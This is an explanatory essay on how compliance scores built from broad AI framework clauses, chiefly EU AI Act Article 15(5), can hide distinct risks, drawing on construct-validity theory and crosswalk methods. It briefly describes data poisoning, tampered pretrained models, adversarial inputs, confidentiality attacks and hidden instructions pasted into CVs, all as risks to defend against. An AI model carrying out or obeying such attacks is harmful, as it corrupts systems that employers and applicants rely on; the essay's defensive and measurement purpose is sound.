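# How broad framework clauses can hide distinct AI risks in compliance scores

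## What a compliance score is and what it is built from

A compliance score is a number or grade that summarises how far an AI system, or the organisation that makes or runs it, meets the requirements of a framework. The framework may be a law, a technical standard or a set of official guidelines. Companies calculate these scores to find gaps in their own work and to show customers and inspectors how well they comply. Vendors sell software that calculates the scores.

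A compliance score condenses a lot of detail. Much of the loss is harmless, since few readers want the full file on every product. But the loss matters when a single requirement covers several protections against quite different dangers, because two systems can then get the same mark on that requirement even though one is far more likely to cause harm.

### From safeguard to total

A compliance score is built from safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to lower a risk. Most frameworks call them "controls". Screening training data for tampering is a safeguard, and so is a rule that a second engineer must approve every new version of a model. An assessor matches each safeguard to a clause, which is one requirement in the framework, and then judges from the evidence how well the safeguards satisfy that clause. This judgement is the clause score, and it may be a yes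 or no, a grade on a short scale or a percentage. The clause scores are then combined into a total, often by averaging them.

Compliance tools differ in how finely they divide a legal article. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, breaks the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity into items that include yes/no statements, such as one that the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.15*, an entry in a commercial control library, treats the whole article as one control and maps it to 34 controls in ten other frameworks. A table of such correspondences is usually called a crosswalk. Crosswalks appeal to companies because evidence gathered for one framework can be reused for the next.

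In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) document most of the steps from framework obligations to a compliance score for AI in road transport. They merged 154 obligations from three frameworks into 12 unified controls, or nearly 13 obligations per control. They then tied the controls to 20 standing documents that serve as evidence, and wrote a tool that calculates how much of the frameworks a given deployment covers. Average coverage was 91.7% for deployments that span vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services. Butt and colleagues state that their results describe the structure of the catalogue and do not establish readiness to comply in operation, though a reader who saw 91.7% on a dashboard might well think the system was nearly ready for inspection.

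People who use compliance scores differ in how much of the detail behind them they see. Microsoft's Compliance Manager has templates for all three frameworks that Butt and colleagues merged. Microsoft offers it to risk and compliance teams, partly for reporting to auditors. Those teams and auditors can open the file behind a score, and so can regulators if they ask for it. Buyers often get a certificate or a completed questionnaire, boards get a figure on a slide, and the public mostly sees scores as published report cards on AI companies. These last three groups have little chance of noticing that two equal scores rest on different safeguards, and they are also the most likely to treat a score as a measure of safety.

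### Three frameworks and their legal force

Most current scores for AI governance draw on one or more of three documents: the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

The EU AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, though its duties start to apply in stages. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for "high-risk" systems. These requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that deploy the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does for uses in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

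These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for the Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Anyone who scores a high-risk system against Article 15 in late 2026 is therefore measuring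 readiness for a duty that does not yet apply, without the full set of standards that should explain how to meet it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework has four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the context of a system and its risks), measure (assessing those risks) and manage (acting on them). These are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and scoring tools usually count the subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Butt and colleagues nevertheless treat 62 of the subcategories as obligations, and it would be hard to calculate a percentage from them otherwise.

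ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and corrections it uses to govern its AI work. Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. Adoption is voluntary, but an accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

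Dhiman mainly objects that crosswalks make these documents look interchangeable. The AI Act governs a particular system and the parties who supply or use it. NIST's framework covers risk management over a system's life, while an ISO certificate covers an organisation's processes. A company may therefore hold the certificate and still sell a system that breaks the Act. The differences also matter commercially, because buyers ask about voluntary frameworks too. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline.

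### The running example: Article 15(5)

One paragraph of the AI Act shows the difficulty well enough to serve as the example throughout. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official wording, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It then turns to weaknesses peculiar to AI. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, of which it names four:

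- Data poisoning: an attacker plants doctored examples in the training data, so that the finished model makes mistakes of the attacker's choosing. One safeguard is to record where each batch of data came from and screen it for anomalies before training.
- Model poisoning, the Act's term for attacks on pre-trained components: someone tampers with a ready-made model that the developer then downloads and builds on. The developer can check the publisher's cryptographic signature, which reveals any change to the file since the publisher signed it.
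- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: the attacker leaves the model alone and designs an input that makes it err, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it that a car's camera misreads. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs of this kind together with the right answers.
- Confidentiality attacks: the attacker extracts information that should stay private, for example by working out from a model's answers whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy, a technique that adds measured noise during training, limits how much any single record can influence the model.

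The paragraph also mentions "model flaws", a catch-all that needs no separate treatment here.

Each of the four is a separate risk route, meaning a path by which harm can come about, and each starts in a different place. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly divides the causes of unintended changes in a model's output into factors that affect the model itself and factors that affect its inputs or training data. The defences are mostly separate too. For example, a valid signature on a downloaded model does not protect against stickers on a road sign. Some defences overlap, since noise that hides one person's record can also reduce the effect of a few poisoned records, but strength on one route is poor evidence of strength on another.

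A broad clause is one that covers several such safeguards, and Article 15(5) is broader than the list suggests. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, attackers may also exploit the ordinary computing infrastructure underneath an AI system, and providers should take that into account as appropriate. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, also concluded that the requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model.

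The US framework from NIST also bundles distinct risks. Its subcategory MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience, and the explanatory text in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, an unofficial copy, groups adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that divides attacks on AI systems more finely, using criteria that include the life-cycle stage at which they occur and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. But its terms are meant for security specialists, and a scorer who works clause by clause never has to use them.

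Suppose two firms sell otherwise similar systems that rank job applications, a high-risk use under Annex III. Firm A vets its training data carefully but has done nothing about manipulated inputs. Firm B has hardened its model against manipulated inputs but does not vet its training data. An assessor who looks for "measures against AI-specific attacks" can mark the requirement as met for both. Yet Firm A's system is probably more exposed, because every applicant writes an input to the system and has a motive to word it so that the model ranks it too highly, whereas poisoning the training data requires access to the firm's data supply. Unvetted training data could easily be the greater risk for a system that learns from material anyone can upload but takes its live inputs from a sealed sensor.

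The central question is when two systems with the same score on this clause can differ greatly in risk. If both firms had defended all four routes equally well and faced similar attackers, their shared score would hide very little difference in risk.

### Meeting a duty and lowering a risk

The example of the two firms does not make Article 15(5) a bad law, because legal compliance and risk scoring serve different purposes. A regulator applying the clause must decide whether or not the provider has met its duty. A risk score is supposed to show the residual risk, which is how much harm to expect once the safeguards are working. The Act requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and that breadth is useful to a regulator, who can look at the facts of hiring and ask why Firm A left the inputs undefended. The breadth causes problems only when somebody replaces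 the regulator's reasoning with a tick and then treats the tick as a measurement of risk.

The Act deals with residual risk in Article 9(5). In the current text, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, a provider's measures must leave a residual risk that is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set beforehand. A good compliance file may therefore already contain much of what a risk score needs, sorted by hazard, but a clause score for Article 15(5) discards that information. Even the judgement under Article 9(5) has only two outcomes, so a system that is barely acceptable gets the same result as one that is well within the acceptable range.

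The Digital Omnibus provides an unusually clear example of the difference between whether a system complies and how well it resists particular attacks. Under a new Article 42(3), some high-risk systems count as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they meet conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the security of digital products in general. One condition is that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements, so the rule does not waive them. A scorer would be right to mark such a system as compliant, but the mark rests on a legal route to compliance and doesn't by itself show how well the system would withstand poisoned data as opposed to a manipulated input.

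NIST's MEASURE 2.7 calls on organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience. An organisation that tests its model, finds it easy to fool and records this has done what the subcategory describes, whatever it then does about the finding under the manage function. A compliance score can also understate how safe a system is. A small firm with excellent defences and hardly any paperwork would rightly fail the documentation duty in Article 11 of the AI Act, even though its system might be less dangerous than that of a competitor with perfect paperwork.

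## Stating what the score is supposed to measure

A low score can be accurate or misleading for a firm with strong defences and poor records, depending on what the score is supposed to measure. Measurement theorists call this property the score's construct. An assessor cannot observe a construct directly and has to infer it from evidence such as records and test results. Anyone building a compliance score should write down the construct before choosing questions or weights, because the same answers can be good evidence for one construct and poor evidence for another.

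### Adherence, protection and residual risk

Compliance scores often blur three constructs. For a system that ranks job applications, they look like this:

| Construct | What a high score would mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the text | The provider has done what Article 15(5) requires | The provider's records, a legal reading of which measures are "appropriate", and agreement between assessors who judge the same file separately |
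| Strength of protection | Attacks of a stated kind and effort mostly fail | Trials of each kind of attack on the system, with the share that succeed |
| Low residual risk | Little harm remains to be expected | The trial results, plus how often people attack the system and how much harm a successful attack does |

The same product can give two organisations equal protection but leave them with different residual risks. Suppose a hospital group and a small chain of shops use the same ranking system. At both, one applicant in fifty tries to trick it with a doctored CV, and a tenth of those attempts succeed. The hospital group, with 40,000 applicants a year, can expect 80 successful deceptions a year, while the shops, with 200 applicants, can expect fewer than one.

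Assessing adherence partly involves assessing risk, because an assessor cannot judge whether a measure is "appropriate" without some view of how dangerous an attack would be.

Labels alone can blur what a score measures. For example, a tool might count policies and sign-offs, which are evidence of adherence. The vendor calls the result "security posture", which sounds like protection, and a board member deciding whether to launch the product takes it as the chance that something will go wrong. Both mistakes are small and understandable, but together they lead the board member to treat a count of documents as a forecast.

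### Construct validity and its two main threats

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea for traits such as anxiety, where no single outcome can show whether a test is accurate. An employer who uses a block puzzle only to predict who will do well at work only has to check those predictions, but a psychologist who says the puzzle measures intelligence needs evidence for that interpretation.

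How easily a compliance score can be checked depends on what it is supposed to measure. For adherence, a court's ruling comes close to a final answer. Protection is harder to check because there is no agreed and complete list of attacks to test against. Residual risk could be checked against actual harm, but serious harm may be rare, and a firm may never notice that somebody poisoned its data. Scholars of country indices dispute whether a score that predicts well also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. But a firm deciding which weakness to fix needs to know what a low score refers to.

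Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. One interpretation of a score can therefore be valid while another interpretation of the same score is not. He applied this to scores for institutions and objects as well as people, and named two major threats to validity.

Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. A checklist for Article 15(5) might cover data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples but omit confidentiality attacks. A ranking system that lets outsiders work out whether a particular person's CV was in its training data could then get full marks. A question that looks complete can also leave something out. A firm can honestly answer yes to "Do you test against adversarial examples?" if it has only tested misspelt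 CVs, even though its applicants are more likely to paste in hidden instructions to the model.

The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick separates irrelevant difficulty, which makes some scores too low, from irrelevant easiness, which makes some too high. If the construct is protection, a checklist that rewards good paperwork is irrelevantly easy for a firm with a large compliance department and irrelevantly hard for a small firm with good engineers and no document templates. Language models probably add to the irrelevant easiness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes job candidates who, when tested on their skill at working with AI, paste the task into the assistant and submit its reply, so the score measures the AI. A firm that has a model draft its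 security policy can raise its compliance score in much the same way.

Whether paperwork is irrelevant to a score depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, documentation is part of adherence because Article 11 requires it, but it is at best indirect evidence of protection.

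Two kinds of evidence help to detect these problems. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures of supposedly different things do measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate both with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale supports anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition. Similarly, a firm's compliance mark for resisting data poisoning should agree with the results of a poisoning trial. It should agree less closely with the firm's mark for handling manipulated inputs, and less closely still with how polished its documents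 are.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, and compared how the others ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This makes sense because many BBQ questions require noticing that a passage does not contain the answer.

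A compliance tool that scores every clause through one questionnaire can have the same problem. If one compliance officer fills in all the answers, the scores for data poisoning and manipulated inputs may rise and fall together because of how well that officer writes.

### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path from an idea to a score into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including which observable things count and how they combine. The instrument is the procedure for observing them, such as a questionnaire or a set of tests with a scoring rule. The measurements are the results of applying the instrument.

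For Article 15(5), the background concept might be "security against attacks peculiar to AI", which an engineer, a lawyer and a rejected applicant would each understand differently. One systematised version would be the success rate of each of the four attacks when the attacker has a stated budget and a week. The instrument would be a set of attack trials with a rule for what counts as success, and the score would be four percentages. Another systematised version would be the share of recommended measures that the firm has in place, and a dashboard could show either version as "Article 15(5): 85%".

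Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument partly so that people without technical training can debate the definition. A works council may have firm views on which attacks on a hiring system matter but no views on how to script them. If nobody writes the definition down, these choices end up in the scoring rules, where only the engineers are likely to find them.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many harms from automated systems to mismatches between a construct and how it was measured. Two of their cases need different fixes. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system tried to measure monthly income, which is a clear enough concept, but it added up pay over a rolling month. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, a problem that better accounting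 would fix. COMPAS, an American tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, arrest records also depend on surveillance and detection, so even a perfect count of arrests would measure something other than offending. A compliance score has the same fault as COMPAS when people use it to judge risk, even if it counts compliance measures perfectly, and more careful auditing will not remove that fault.

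For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of the articles, 61.2% treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, which the paper recommends measuring separately. Just 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, some of it only a remark that the design captured users' intentions better, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat rough, since reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately well.

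According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on single, isolated exchanges with a model. If the construct is safety in use, these benchmarks clearly underrepresent it. Compliance scores are not benchmarks and may not do as badly. But their builders have a similar and arguably harder task, because they start from legal language that its drafters never meant as a definition for measurement.

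### Do safeguards reflect a property or make it up?

A construct can relate to its indicators, the observable things that go into the score, in two main ways. The type of relationship determines which statistics are worth calculating.

In a reflective model, one underlying property causes all the indicators, as a child's reading ability affects her answer to every question on a reading test. Each indicator *y*ᵢ equals the property *η* multiplied by a loading *λ*ᵢ, plus an error:

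*y*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ

Indicators with a common cause should correlate. If all variables are standardized and the errors are uncorrelated, two indicators with loadings of 0.8 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The indicators are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one makes the score less precise but does not change what it measures.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the property:

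*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ζ*

Each *γ* is a weight, and *ζ* stands for whatever the list leaves out. Most compliance totals are simply weighted sums, which have no *ζ*. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, calls such a total a composite. The usual example of a formative construct is socioeconomic status, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* describes as a combination of occupation, education, residence and income. A pay rise improves someone's status but leaves their education unchanged. Formative indicators may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox concluded in 1991 that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct" (quoted in Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008).

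The safeguards under Article 15(5) fit the formative model if the construct is protection. When a firm starts checking the signatures on the models it downloads, its protection improves, but its own model is still just as easy to fool with a doctored CV. The firm also couldn't replace signature checks with defences against doctored CVs, or the reverse. The formative model fits most other broad clauses too, because their safeguards deal with different risks or fail in different ways.

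Treating such safeguards as reflective can do real damage. Suppose a scoring company rates many firms on four of them (screening of training data, signature checks, differential privacy and adversarial training) and then tests the ratings for internal consistency, meaning how closely they hang together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* indicators on a standard scale with an average correlation of *r*, it is

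*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose screening, signature checks and differential privacy correlate with one another at 0.7, because the same data engineers look after all three, while adversarial training correlates with each of them at only 0.1. The average correlation is 0.4 and alpha is 0.73. A test designer would normally consider dropping the item that fits worst. If the company drops adversarial training, alpha rises to 0.88. The score now looks more reliable, but it no longer measures defences against manipulated inputs, so Firm A, which has none, could get full marks.

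Kruasom warns against deleting indicators on statistical grounds like these. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* reports that an expert panel on health questionnaires went further, agreeing that internal consistency cannot be interpreted unless the items form a reflective model. The panel's example is a stress questionnaire that lists events such as job loss, divorce and a death in the family. These events are not expected to correlate, so a low alpha would be no reason to remove any of them.

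Even a negative correlation between the parts of a score can be harmless. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines a composite of three refusal benchmarks with an average correlation of −0.18, and treats reversing one of the scores as a correction. Reversing it makes sense if the composite is meant to measure a general tendency to refuse. But one of the benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and Desai and colleagues found that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on this. If the composite is meant to measure good judgement about when to refuse, it should include both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the negative correlation reflects a real trade-off that a buyer would want to know about.

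A formative score needs other evidence. Kruasom lists coverage of the construct's content, the relevance of each indicator, relations with outside measures and the effect of leaving an indicator out. For Article 15(5), the simplest check is to compare the checklist with the known routes of attack and look for gaps, and it may also be the most useful.

Internal consistency is still useful within a single route. Ten differently worded attempts to slip instructions into a CV plausibly test the same weakness, so if a model resisted nine and failed on the tenth, the tester would have good reason to look more closely at the tenth.

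### The case for a common safety culture

Someone might object that a firm's safeguards do have a common cause. Managers who take security seriously will probably have their staff vet the data, check the signatures and attack their own models, while careless managers will skimp on all of it. On this view the safeguards are effects of a safety culture, and a high correlation between them is good evidence that the score measures that culture.

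Changing a single indicator can test this. *Formative and Reflective Models* explains that in a reflective model, changing an indicator directly should not affect the underlying property, just as warming a thermometer with your hand does not warm the room. If a careless firm installs a signature checker because a large customer insists on it, the danger from tampered models falls even though the firm's culture has not changed. The checker is then a poor symptom of culture but still part of the firm's protection. So the objection may well be right about culture without being right about protection, since the same safeguards can be effects of a firm's culture and components of its protection.

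A high correlation would not establish that culture is the cause, because large firms can afford more of every safeguard and firms that buy the same compliance software will produce similar answers. Mukundan and colleagues also note that indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias. Similarly, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?* that measures of trust should not simply reproduce income or the quality of institutions. A proposed measure of safety culture would at least have to predict firms' behavior better than company size and security budget do.

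Suppose, though, that culture is a strong common cause, with a loading of 0.8 on every safeguard, so that any two correlate at 0.64. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 28% of the firms above the median on one safeguard will still be below the median on any other given safeguard. An average over many firms might still be useful despite errors of that size. But a buyer assessing one firm, and concerned mainly about manipulated inputs, has little reason to accept such errors when a direct test is possible.

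*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single underlying property, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, explains how 81 AI models respond to 398 prompts in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. A common cause is plausible because developers train their models to refuse. Yet the best statistical model with one dimension predicted held-back results clearly less well (prediction error 0.322) than one with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text (0.258). This suggests that a plausible common cause is not enough to justify a single score, though it hardly refutes the idea of a safety culture, since refusals by AI models are very different from safeguards in firms.

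Safety culture could still be worth measuring, particularly as a guide to how a firm will cope with attacks that no checklist covers yet. Anyone measuring it should say that this is what the score is meant to measure, and should collect evidence that a firm cannot easily produce by meeting a customer's demand or buying software, such as how quickly it acted on the last weakness its own staff reported.

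## Mapping safeguards to clauses

After deciding what a compliance score should measure, its builders need to decide which safeguards count towards which clause. They record these decisions in a table called a crosswalk. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later because the people who calculate or read the score usually see only the finished table.

### How to make a crosswalk

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe how NIST wants experts to map other documents to its cybersecurity and privacy publications. They expect the method (IR 8477) to work for other subjects too, and it suits AI frameworks well enough.

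A mapper begins by writing down who will use the crosswalk and why, since this determines how much detail it needs. For example, NIST's catalogue of security controls has 20 families, each with several controls. Mapping to the families is quick but gives users little information, while mapping every item at the lowest level can take too long to be practical.

The mapper next extracts the obligations. A single article often contains several, so the mapper splits it into requirements that an assessor can check one at a time. Butt and colleagues, whose crosswalk covers AI in road transport, gave each requirement an identifier, a one-sentence statement and a note of the minimum evidence needed to show compliance.

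The mapper then compares requirements from different documents. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish comparisons based on wording, on meaning, and on what happens when someone carries the requirement out. Two NIST frameworks contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both terms refer to the same people. Wording alone is unreliable for finding matches. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, compared a program that matches requirements by shared words with links they had chosen themselves. The program scored only about 0.30 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the right links and penalises wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

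After comparing two requirements, the mapper records how they are related. Scarfone and colleagues take five relations from set theory. Here they are for some rules that a firm might have, each compared with Article 15(5), the AI Act's paragraph on attacks against AI systems:

| Relation to Article 15(5) | Example of a firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal | The duties of Article 15(5) in plainer words |
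| Subset | Screen all training data for signs of poisoning |
| Superset | Everything in Article 15(5), plus backup systems for power cuts |
| Overlap ("intersects with") | Protect all company data from theft, which includes private data in the model but also the payroll files |
| None | Publish how much electricity training uses |

A plain crosswalk records only that two items are related. That is enough for someone who wants to know where to read more, but a scoring tool that uses it can't distinguish a full match from a slight overlap and may well count both as full matches.

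Set relations work best between two requirements. To map a safeguard to a clause, another option from the same NIST report often fits better. The mapper records that the safeguard "supports" the clause, and whether it is one example of how to meet the clause, an integral part of meeting it, or something that must come first. Checking the signatures on downloaded models is one example of how to guard against tampered models, since a firm could also avoid them by training its own from scratch.

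The mapper should also record the reason for each relation so that others can challenge it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a representative sample early on. When the crosswalk will feed a score, it is probably better for a second person to map the sample without seeing the first person's answers, because reviewers can easily accept what is already in the table.

Language models can do some of this work. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) tried using them to extract safeguards from 13 documents for *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted items, so people did the extraction. Newer models are probably more reliable. AspisAI lets a model propose links but accepts only those that pass fixed checks, including agreement with NIST's published references. This keeps out invented links, though it may also reject good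 ones that NIST never published.

### Four ways to lose information

Merging different safeguards causes the most obvious loss. Butt and colleagues have a single control for robustness and security, which combines Article 15(5) with Article 15(4), on errors and faults, and with items from the other two frameworks. Its objective is to test resilience to "perturbations, adversarial inputs, and cyber threats". None of the 12 controls' objectives mentions poisoned training data, although Article 15(5) does. An operator who tests thoroughly for manipulated inputs could therefore honestly mark the control as done. A careful auditor could still notice the omission because the crosswalk keeps a link back to Article 15(5), but someone who reads only the control's score could not.

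Information also disappears when a compliance tool treats partial overlap as full coverage. New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools, requires a disparate impact calculation, which compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) links this law to a general control on fairness testing and adds the calculation as a required task. A crosswalk without that task would give full credit to a firm that had only compared error rates between groups.

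Partial overlaps are especially misleading when software follows them from one document to the next. For example, a rule against data theft overlaps with Article 15(5), which includes screening training data for poisoning, but the rule and the screening have nothing in common.

A crosswalk may also credit one safeguard under many clauses. In a worked example from AspisAI, a firm shows that it has an approved access policy and that 95% of its accounts use multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The software evaluates this evidence once and marks three requirements as met, one each in ISO/IEC 27001 (a security standard), NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the British scheme Cyber Essentials. The compliance record is correct, since all three require secure login, but it would be misleading to count the three met requirements as three separate protections.

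Suppose a checklist has six clauses. Multi-factor login satisfies three of them, and data screening, signature checks and adversarial training satisfy one each. A firm with only multi-factor login scores 50%, while a firm with only data screening and signature checks scores 33% despite having two safeguards. Reporting the number of distinct safeguards next to the score would at least make this discrepancy visible.

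Finally, a crosswalk that starts from clauses has no row for a risk that no clause names. Suppose a system that ranks job applicants passes its results to two AI agents, one that checks backgrounds and one that proposes salaries, and a ranking mistake spreads to both. Each system might satisfy Article 15(5) on its own. Dhiman notes that the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all deal only partly with AI agents. The general duty in Article 9 to identify risks may well cover this case, but nothing would prompt a scorer who goes through the security clauses one by one to check for it. The remedy is to compare the crosswalk with a separate list of risks, like the one Eisenberg and colleagues built into their framework.

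### What three published crosswalks show

Butt and colleagues give an unusually open account of how they made their crosswalk, UGAF-ITS. It covers 154 obligations, with 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework. For each pair of obligations that might belong together, they asked whether both require the same action on the same object, whether one document would satisfy an assessor who asked about either, and whether meeting one always means meeting the other. Only a "no" to the first question can block a merger. Using that question, they separated training data checks into two controls, one for data quality and one for bias. If one of two merged obligations is stricter, the control adopts that one.

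The procedure that produced the 12 controls is careful, but its results depend heavily on what counts as the same action. If the action is "test resilience", it covers both showing a camera a doctored road sign and planting bad examples in the system's training data, so a single control can include both.

Butt and colleagues also tried a version with only eight controls, one for each broad subject. The structural measures they used to judge the crosswalk were the same as with 12 controls, apart from the reduction in the number of controls. They acknowledge this, and justify the extra four because they separate work that happens at different stages and has different owners. Readers could therefore hardly tell from the headline figures whether the crosswalk had merged safeguards that ought to be separate. Butt and colleagues also tried a finer version with 36 controls, but allowed mergers only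 within one framework. That version therefore split the obligations by source document and did not test splitting them by risk.

The 91.7% average coverage is the mean of 94.5% for ISO/IEC 42001, 91.9% for the AI Act and 88.7% for NIST's framework. Butt and colleagues call this "scoped" coverage because they removed some items before counting. They left out eight of about 45 AI Act obligations, which concern assessment bodies, market surveillance and product marking, and ten of NIST's 72 subcategories, which concern organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement. Counting the omitted items as uncovered would lower both percentages to about 76%. It is reasonable to leave out work that only an outside inspector can do, but leaving out stakeholder engagement is harder to justify because a transport authority can consult its own stakeholders.

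The coverage figure also depends on very little information about the deployment. The software reads a file that lists each AI component, where it runs, its risk level and who owns it. It uses the locations to work out which controls apply, then counts the obligations linked to those controls. A pedestrian detector that misses half of all pedestrians would get the same coverage as one that misses none. A rural junction with two components and a single owner reaches 88.1%, only 3.6 points less than a city junction with 12 components and three owners.

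The other headline figure, a 45.9% reduction in evidence, is based on a count of documents. Butt and colleagues estimated that an organisation handling the three frameworks separately would normally produce 37 documents, and they replaced these with 20 shared ones. If the original number were 33, the reduction would be 39.4%, and if it were 41, it would be 51.2%. Across their four example deployments, the reduction ranges from 25% to 50%. Organisations might well welcome less duplicate paperwork, but producing fewer documents does not make the system safer.

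Butt and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They checked that their catalogue is internally consistent and that its properties hold across four deployments they invented. They did not test whether practitioners agree with the mappings or whether the framework works in the field, which is why they warn about operational readiness.

Eisenberg and colleagues, who work at the governance software company Credo AI, argue for efficiency more directly. Their Unified Control Framework links 42 controls to both legal requirements and about 50 risk scenarios. A documentation control, for example, helps with the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and Colorado's AI law, and also reduces the risk that users rely on a system too much or too little. A firm can do the work once and use it for all of these purposes, and when a new law arrives, it only has to map the new requirements to its existing controls. This is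 a strong argument, especially for a small compliance team that would otherwise spend its time on duplicate forms.

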